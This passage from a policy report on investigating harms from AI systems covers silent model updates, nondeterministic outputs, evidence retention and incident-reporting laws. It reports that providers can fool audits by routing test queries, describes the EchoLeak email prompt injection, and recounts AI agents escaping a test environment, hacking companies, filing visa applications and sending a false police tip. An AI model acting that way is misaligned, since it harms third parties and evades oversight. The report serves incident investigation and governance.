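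Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. That share exaggerates the difference between open-weight and other models, because most of the sample was probably open-weight. Comparing changes per endpoint-year of observation is fairer. The 37 endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years, or roughly 0.3 per endpoint-year. The other providers, which mostly host open-weight models, had 34 in about 32 endpoint-years, or roughly 1.1 per endpoint-year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, which is some evidence that its API snapshots were stable in that period.

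No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. The researchers had asked some providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms. At least one real change may have been trivial. The tokens at one endpoint suddenly looked different while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

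### Tests that see only text

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. Tests of the other endpoints have to rely on the text they return.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 41% and "no" 40%, it nearly always outputs "yes" at a low temperature, but a tiny change to the model can switch its usual answer to "no". They report that this works about as well as using log probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. They easily found suitable prompts for models that answer without reasoning first. Each endpoint needs its own prompts, and an update may make them useless by breaking the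 tie.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same prompts for every endpoint. Each check collects 800 short answers, converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them with an earlier set. In controlled trials, the system detected a new model version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

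One of this system's alarms was confirmed, unlike the 37 suspected changes. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which said it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The system also monitored several companies that served the same model, Kimi K2. It found no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm. Alarms that frequent can't help an investigator work out which change came before a harm.

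### Providers that hide a substitution

The methods above assume that the provider isn't trying to defeat them. A dishonest provider could charge for a large model and secretly run a cheaper one. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, and its account of the 2025 faults supports that, but customers can't independently check such a statement.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a provider could substitute a different model without being detected. They trained software to distinguish answers written by four models from answers written by lower-precision copies of the same models. The software was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A provider can make detection even harder by using the lower-precision copy for only some requests, or by recognising test questions and sending those to the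 original model. A monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour would be easy to recognise.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test whose questions don't form a recognisable pattern. The test compares the provider's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs, so outsiders can use it only for open-weight models.

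The later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only audits are "fundamentally unreliable" and argues that normal fluctuation defeats tests based on log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for an honest provider, since averaging many replies from the same endpoint removes much of the fluctuation. The pessimism seems justified for a provider that hides substitutions. Chauvin and colleagues accept that a provider could recognise or block their queries, though they think getting caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

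Cai and colleagues recommend hardware attestation instead. Some processors can run software in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware calculates a short code from the program and weights loaded there and signs it with a key built into the chip. A customer can check the signature and compare the code with the one for the advertised model. If the provider loads a lower-precision copy, the codes will differ. The researchers found that running the model this way slowed it only modestly.

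The provider must agree to install such a system, and a developer of a closed model must also publish the code that customers should expect. The guarantee covers only what is inside the sealed area. If the system prompt and filters run elsewhere, somebody can alter them, as somebody altered Grok's prompt, without changing the code.

### From a detected change to a harm

An alarm from one of these tests indicates roughly when a system changed but not why, because new weights, a different prompt and a replacement graphics chip can all shift the same probabilities. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found that answers varied over 30 days of its own tests, but could not attribute the variation to any particular mechanism.

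The size of the change doesn't measure danger either. An update that makes a chatbot better at recognising a suicidal user might produce a large S. A small change to a filter that checks finished answers might let through lethal advice without affecting the first token.

Monitoring APIs' log probabilities would probably have missed all four company cases. OpenAI described its sycophantic update as a change to ChatGPT, the altered Grok prompts were on X, and the Claude Code changes in 2026 did not affect the API. Anthropic's 2025 faults did affect its API, but Cai and colleagues list that API among those that don't return log probabilities. Researchers could monitor the chatbots' text instead, but they would need to send enough questions to notice a fault that affects fewer than 1% of requests.

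The date of a change can still be useful when reports of harm are also dated, as the Eprex investigation showed. If reports of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot rise two days after an alarm, the provider has good reason to examine what it changed that week, although heavier use or a greater willingness to complain could also explain the rise.

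## 2025 to 2026: investigating outputs that cannot be reproduced

When a provider investigates a harmful answer, an engineer will probably start by asking the chatbot the same question again. Suppose a user reports that the chatbot recommended twice the safe dose of a painkiller, but it tells the engineer the correct dose. The user may have been mistaken. Even if the report is accurate, though, the new answer can differ from the original for several reasons.

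| Cause | What happened | What a faithful replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The software drew a different word from the same probabilities | Many repeated tries |
| Numerical variation | The server was more or less busy, which changed how it rounded numbers | Software that calculates each answer the same way at any load |
| Changed or retired system | The provider replaced the weights, system prompt or a filter | A working copy of the old system |
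| Lost context | The original answer depended on earlier messages, saved memories or a web page that has since changed | A record of everything the model received |

### Chance, rounding and busy servers

Before the software draws a token at random, it uses the temperature, *T*, to turn the model's score for each candidate, *z*, into a probability. Chauvin and colleagues give the standard formula:

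probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all candidates)

Suppose the only candidates are the safe dose, with a score of 5, and the dangerous dose, with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot gives the dangerous dose 4.7% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 0.25% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the candidate with the highest score, so the dangerous dose never appears. An engineer who sets the temperature to zero to get a consistent answer may therefore remove the randomness that led to the harm.

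Even at a temperature of zero, the same question can produce different answers. Horace He explained the main reason in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

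A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software often divides long sums among the chip's processors differently for small and large batches, because a small batch would otherwise leave some processors idle. This changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the model's scores. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model may then choose a different one, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

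Many engineers had instead blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this rarely matters, because the programs that run language models generally avoid operations whose results depend on that order. When its researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception, in which a default component on Nvidia's H100 chip produced different answers even when a request ran alone. In one case a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens. Switching off the component solved the problem.

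To measure the effect of batching, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order at any load, which engineers call batch-invariant inference. Ordinary software might split 1,000 tokens of conversation into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer, larger pieces when it is busy. Batch-invariant software could always use pieces of 256, with the last 232 tokens in a smaller piece. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but it is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds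 with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs that many companies use to run models, now offer reproducible outputs as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the option slows SGLang by 34% on average. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels its version a beta and lists the tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

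The slowdown can be much larger. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran two larger models on four chips and found that these modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary software. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast routines and holds constant the few values that would otherwise make the software switch routines as the load changes. If other engineers can match that result, speed will no longer be a strong reason to avoid batch-invariant inference.

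Such software would help with harm reports only if providers ran it all the time. If a provider switches it on only after a complaint, the engineer will get the same answer on every try, but it may not be the one the user received. In the Feynman test, even the most common of the 80 answers appeared only 78 times in 1,000. Qi and colleagues' system makes answers repeatable only for requests that an operator selects, which takes less computing power, but nobody knows in advance which conversation will lead to a complaint. A provider could perhaps select all conversations in a medical app.

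Batching rarely changes the substance of an answer. Xin and colleagues found that a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Qi and colleagues found that it changed 2 of 188 function calls, the instructions a model sends to a tool. When an engineer can't reproduce an output that gave a dangerous dose, random sampling, an update or missing context is usually a more likely explanation than batching.

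### Why a seed does not fix the version

Xin and colleagues write the output of a model as a function of everything that can affect it:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here *x* is the prompt, *s* is the random seed, and *M* is the model's code and weights. *D* is the deployment, which includes the serving software and the type of chip. *T* is the set of fixed values that control which numerical routines run (not the temperature), and *B* is the state of the batch. Batch-invariant inference removes the effect of *B*. Setting a seed fixes *s*, but the provider can still change *M* and *D*.

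Suppose a seed makes the software draw the number 0.605, and the software chooses the safe answer if the draw is below that answer's probability. A version that gives the safe answer a probability of 61% will choose it. After an update lowers that probability to 60%, the same seed produces the dangerous answer. At temperature zero, the software picks the new version's most probable token, which may also differ from the old version's.

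OpenAI introduced a seed setting for its API in 2023 but promised only its best effort at consistency. It also sent a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that changed when the company altered the numerical configuration of its servers, perhaps a few times a year. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers often vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers tend to vary more. A fingerprint can help an investigator see that the servers changed between two requests, but it can't be used to restore the old configuration.

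Customers have since lost some of these controls. A user on OpenAI's developer forum pointed out in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI was phasing out the seed in its older interface and had not included it in the newer one. According to OpenRouter, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a customer sets, so an outside investigator can't remove that model's random sampling.

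### Estimating a rate

One failed replay is very weak evidence that a report is wrong. If a chatbot gives the dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a single replay will fail to reproduce it 99.9% of the time, which is almost as often as if the chatbot never gave that answer.

The number of independent tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing an output at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability of the output on each try.

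| Probability of the harmful answer | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the dangerous answer never appears in 1,000 tries, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. A 0.3% chance may still be too high for a popular product. If 100,000 people ask a similar question each week, up to 300 of them could receive it.

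An investigator can learn more by estimating how often the harmful answer occurs than by trying to reproduce it once. To do this, the investigator sends the original input many times with the original settings, counts the harmful answers and calculates a margin of error. If 6 of 2,000 answers are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 0.65%.

The same method can test whether an update made the harm more likely, if the provider still has both versions. Suppose the old version gives 4 harmful answers in 2,000 tries and the new one gives 16. The new version's rate is four times as high, and the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.3 to 16. The investigator can be fairly confident that the rate rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Unlike a rise in complaints, this comparison does not depend on how many people used each version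 or how willing they were to report harm.

Generating the replies is fairly cheap. At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, 2,995 replies of 500 tokens each to a 10,000-token conversation would cost about $108. Judging the replies may cost more. If an automatic checker wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, it will raise about 30 false alarms among them, when the investigator expects only three real cases. A person who knows the subject should therefore read every flagged reply, along with a sample of the others in case the checker misses some harms.

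The tries also need to be independent, so the investigator should spread them over several accounts in case the routing is sticky, as it was in Anthropic's 2025 fault. The estimate applies only to the wording tested. A spelling mistake or a mention of the patient's age might make the dangerous answer much more common, so a few variations are worth testing too.

### Replaying a long conversation

Harmful answers often come late in a conversation. If an engineer resends only the user's messages, the chatbot will write new replies, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. If the harmful reply was the twentieth, and each of the 19 before it has an independent 90% chance of staying close enough to the original, only about 14% of replays will reach the twentieth reply with all the earlier ones close enough. In the rest, the user's later messages may make little sense because they respond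 to things the chatbot did not write this time.

A better method is to give the model the actual history, including the chatbot's original replies, up to the user's last message before the harmful answer, and then sample the next reply many times. This estimates how often the chatbot would give the harmful answer at that point, but not how often conversations reach that point. A chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a user's delusions might have gone wrong ten replies earlier, so the investigator should also sample from several earlier points.

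Even an accurate copy of the visible conversation may omit other material the model received, such as saved memories from previous chats, a document that the retrieval component found, or the model's own hidden reasoning from earlier turns. Rebuilding a conversation can also change how the software treats that reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI noted that GPT-6.2 changed how one of its programming interfaces preserves reasoning when a developer edits the earlier part of a conversation. If an engineer investigating the Claude Code bug that repeatedly deleted old reasoning had replayed a conversation with the full reasoning included, the replay would not have reproduced the bug.

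Investigators need to take more care when rerunning AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A live web page may have changed since the incident, and a new search may return different results. Rerunning the agent with real tools could also resend an email or repeat a purchase. Investigators should supply the recorded result of each earlier tool call and stop the agent before it acts.

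### What to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed list of evidence for such investigations. It distinguishes three kinds of cause. System factors are choices about training, prompts and software. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes, such as overlooking an important instruction. The table summarizes the paper's recommendations.

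| Evidence | What to put in the incident report | What to keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or parts without sensitive information | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including system prompts, user prompts, reasoning, actions and filter results, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as temperature and seed | Technical documentation, a log of changes for each version, and a way to give investigators access to the same version in the same environment |
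| Tools | Name, version, instructions, permitted actions and access requirements | Each attempted action, the information the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

Ezell and colleagues apply the list to EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential information, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices do not explain why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's own, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as the assistant received it, the prompts that the software built from it, the model's written reasoning and the history of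 changes to Microsoft's defences. The written reasoning would help but might not be conclusive, because it doesn't always reflect what led to a model's answer.

The change log is especially useful when a replay is impossible. If the provider loosened a filter on Tuesday and the harm occurred on Wednesday, the log gives investigators a plausible cause to examine. They can't test that cause properly unless the provider kept the old filter.

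Providers also need to keep the snapshot itself, much as drug companies keep reserve samples of each lot. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model. But weights are only part of a deployed system. To test the system a user encountered in March 2026, a provider also needs that month's system prompt, filters, routing rules and serving software, and preferably the same type of chip.

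### How long providers keep conversations

In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the provider normally stores nothing.

In June 2026, when it released the more capable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring all customers to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. It would then delete them unless it needed them for a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. The change affected organisations that had previously had zero retention. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer apps.

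CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, after businesses objected. The article adds that OpenAI had announced a system the month before to monitor its most capable models for safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers. Such monitoring may stop some harms as they happen, but it leaves no conversation to replay if someone reports a harm that it missed. By the release of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still listed a 30-day requirement for these models but allowed zero retention with Anthropic's express permission.

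A thirty-day retention period is short compared with the delays of six months or more in some medical device reports. If a patient complains six weeks after a clinic's chatbot gave dangerous advice, the model's provider may already have deleted the exchange, leaving investigators to depend on the clinic's records. A customer with zero retention can't recover the exchange by changing the setting after an incident, because Anthropic applies the change only to later requests.

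### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. A provider that keeps those conversations for years gives hackers a reason to steal them and anyone with the power to demand access a reason to use it. Removing names only partly solves this problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite research showing that attackers can often recover sensitive information from data that was meant to be anonymised. They also point out that collecting less data makes it harder to trace the causes of an incident.

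This is a strong objection to keeping every conversation for years, but a much weaker one to keeping the rest of the evidence. Old system prompts, filters and change logs usually contain no user data, and the provider already protects its weights as trade secrets. A provider could delete conversations after 30 days and still keep a working copy of each version for years. If a user who saved a conversation came forward a year later, the provider could test it on the version that produced it.

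Ezell and colleagues suggest that providers keep conversations for a short default period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make financial decisions. Extending the period only after an incident protects most users' privacy, but it works only if someone notices the harm before the logs are deleted. Automatic detection isn't enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. If users report as few harms as doctors do, most harmful conversations will still be deleted when the default period ends.

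Users could also donate their own transcripts when they report a harm. They would control what they share, although a transcript may contain private details about other people. A donated transcript can arrive long after the provider has deleted its copy, but it normally lacks the system prompt, the hidden reasoning and the exact version, and the user may have shortened or edited it. OpenAI lets users include a conversation's identifier when they report a problem, so its staff can find the matching logs. If the provider stored the version and settings under the same identifier and kept that short record after deleting the conversation, an investigator could still match a late report to the right system.

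## 2020 to December 2026: from incident databases to mandatory AI reports

A user who has saved a harmful conversation can send it to the provider, but the provider has little reason to make it public. Volunteers and researchers therefore began to collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, relies mostly on press reports and ranks its most active contributors on a leaderboard. Sidhu and colleagues say it covers alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for incidents. It defines an incident as harm that has happened, so a near miss can count as an incident in the database but not in the OECD's monitor.

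Both collections depend on what journalists hear about and consider newsworthy. They will probably include a death that leads to a lawsuit but miss a chatbot that gives hundreds of people slightly wrong doses. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that twelve database entries represented at least 10,000 harms, which suggests how much is missing. Journalists also rarely report which snapshot of a model was involved, because the companies don't show it to them or to users.

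Carnegie Mellon University (2026) argued in a presentation that a mandatory federal collection would provide first-hand, validated reports. It also suggested linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which list details such as a system's purpose and who is responsible for it.

### The case for copying medicine

In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended adverse event reporting to California's governor, partly because it might make some new laws unnecessary. Reports may reveal a problem that a regulator already has the power to fix. Reports may also reveal a gap in regulators' powers, which would give lawmakers a specific reason to act.

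Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make the fullest case for mandatory reporting in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper from Stanford. Companies know far more than regulators about how their products fail. When a company describes its own risks, as American firms do in investor filings, it can keep to generalities. A duty to report applies to a specific event, so the company has less choice about what to mention. The paper also argues that licensing and auditing need large investments that governments may not make.

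The paper compares 11 American reporting systems, most of them for medicine, transport and computer security, and recommends both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users and businesses that build on a model could report anything else. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had argued for this combination in 2024, and the FDA's device rules already use it.

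The best-known example of voluntary reporting is in aviation. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and in return they get some protection from penalties such as suspension of their flying certificate. Gailmard and colleagues credit this system with a marked improvement in safety culture. This is a weaker claim than crediting it with a measured fall in accidents, and aviation became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

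Public access to reports can also help. RADAR, a group of academic researchers founded in 1998, independently investigated drug reactions. It found reactions to cancer treatments and blood thinners that trials and passive surveillance had missed, and its work led to new FDA warnings.

### Three objections

Reporting could be a heavy burden for both sides. The hypothetical chatbot with a million conversations a week and one harm per thousand would generate 52,000 reports a year if its provider had to report every harm. The US AI Safety Institute, the government's main centre of AI expertise at the time, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, or about $190 for each of this one chatbot's reports.

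Gailmard and colleagues accept this objection, so they want mandatory reports to cover only severe events at first. They also concede that a narrow list may direct scarce staff towards more speculative dangers and away from harms that already occur, such as bias.

The second objection is that nobody agrees on what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. Medicine mostly avoids this problem by counting patients. If an AI provider files one report about a faulty update, the count is the same whether the update harmed five people or 5,000.

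Third, AI may change too fast for a reporting system modeled on medicine's. Categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification by technology that predates the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Gailmard and colleagues reply that lawmakers can revise the categories, as California did when it added biometric data to its data breach law.

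That reply covers the wording of the rules but not changes to the product. A drug regulator can add up ten years of reports about the same tablet, but ten years of reports about "ChatGPT" would mix dozens of systems. Totals under one product name are therefore a poor basis for comparison, but the reports are still worth collecting. Six reports were enough to prompt the recall of the Cutter vaccine because they identified the manufacturer and the pattern was unusual. A few reports about an AI system could be just as informative if they identified the version.

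Gailmard and colleagues also point out that regulators would lack figures on how much people use a model and how often they ask it a particular kind of question, but they do not solve this problem.

### Two duties in European law

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report a "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

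Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. A provider has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. It may send an incomplete report first and add details later.

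The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This is a higher threshold than for unprompted reports about medicines, which don't require a view on the cause. A provider that sincerely doubts its software contributed to a death could conclude that it doesn't have to report it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But the article has an effect only where the rules on high-risk systems apply, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules. The latest dates in its proposal were December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 73 will produce few reports before the end of 2027.

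Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This is the closest AI law comes to a rule against discarding a suspect lot of a product. The provider does not have to leave a dangerous system running, because it can change the system once it has told the authorities. A rule like this would have allowed OpenAI to restore the old model on the same day it found that its April 2025 update flattered users.

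But the rule refers to investigations, and a routine update that replaces the faulty version a week later is arguably not one. The provider might not yet know that anyone was harmed. For a product that changes often, routine updates are probably a greater threat to the evidence than investigations are.

Two other requirements in the Act, taken together, could help an investigator work out which version of a high-risk system was running on a given day. The system's technical documentation must state its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and providers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither requirement covers a chatbot that isn't classed as high-risk.

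A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail for the powerful models under Article 55. Companies that sign it agree to report the model involved, the chain of events, and the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed to the harmful output. They also agree to report related patterns, including data on near misses, and to keep incident records for at least five years. "The model involved" could mean an exact snapshot or only a product name, and the code does not mention the system prompt or filters in force at the time.

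### The first test in Brussels

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the event publicly and notified the AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

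OpenAI reported anyway, so nobody had to settle the question. It will matter more when a company does not want to report and can cite the same definition.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

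Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

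Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not reach the threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no escape by an AI agent had clearly reached the threshold.

A report under California's law includes the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the model's version, the number of users or any logs. Members of the public can also report, but only the same four kinds of event. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

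New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version tied reporting to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline will make little difference if the definition excludes nearly all incidents.

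### Washington, October and November 2026

American federal law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the rules that may apply in particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when certain personal data leak. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

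The White House tried to change this after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted real visa applications on a State Department website. In October, the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (the administration's term for AI is "super intelligence"), said that all AI companies must report and remedy security incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force then held its first formal meeting, where it did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

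The day after that meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker uses hidden instructions to trick an agent, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not consider the attack the primary cause of a control incident.

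The agencies separately define near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the practices include channels for sharing information about near misses with the government. They also include preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstructing what the agent did and looking for the root cause. This list is much more useful to an investigator than California's short description, but companies don't have to follow it.

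In November, administration officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that fear of punishment would not discourage reports. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) calls this a turnaround, because a month earlier the same task force had warned of consequences for companies that failed to report.

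More detailed federal guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. It lists these areas for future work: evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, businesses and users.

### What the rules ask for

The table compares the rules on four kinds of information that an investigator of a changing product needs.

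| Rule | Version | Exposure | Near misses | Preserved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55, with the voluntary code | The model involved | No | Yes, if connected with a serious incident | Incident records for at least five years |
| EU Article 73 | In the technical documentation | No | No | Logs for at least six months, and a limit on altering the system |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Only some cases of deception by a model | No |
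| Federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Not among the ten main practices | Not among the ten main practices | Yes | Yes |

The missing exposure figures are a serious weakness, because without them a rise in reports may show only that a system gained users. Providers already count conversations for billing and planning, so a quarterly total for each version should be easy to supply. Providers that consider the figures commercially sensitive could give them to the regulator in confidence.

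The rules also cover different harms. Suppose a general chatbot tells a parent to give a small child a dangerous dose of painkiller, and the child is seriously injured. This could be a serious incident under Article 55 if the chatbot runs on one of the most powerful models. It would not normally fall under Article 73, because a general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system. It would not count in California or New York, where the definition covers catastrophes, stolen weights and loss of control. It also would not be a control incident under the federal practices, because the chatbot answered the question and broke no restriction on its actions.

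American AI reporting rules therefore leave out the kind of harm that most resembles an adverse drug reaction. A company might still have to report it under other laws, for example if the chatbot were a medical device.

### Months before anyone was told

Several disclosures in 2026 came late, for different reasons. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The visa applications dated from May and August, and Anthropic told the State Department about them on 8 October.

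OpenAI was slow to report a breach it had already discovered. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a government health statistics site, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

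A deadline that starts on discovery, such as California's, would address OpenAI's month of silence. It would have done little about the Philadelphia tip, which went undetected for about two months before Anthropic found it and reported it fairly soon afterward. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have shortened the delay of nearly three months by at most a week or two.

Better monitoring and easier ways for outsiders to complain help more with that kind of delay than a shorter deadline does. The federal practices recommend that companies set up channels for reports from affected third parties, who may be the first to notice a problem. However, a police department that receives a false tip can't easily tell that an AI agent wrote it.

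Delay also costs evidence, since the provider may by then have deleted the conversations and updated the system.

### GovAI's proposed repairs

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed seven changes to the American state laws and the EU rules:

1. Require reports of near misses.
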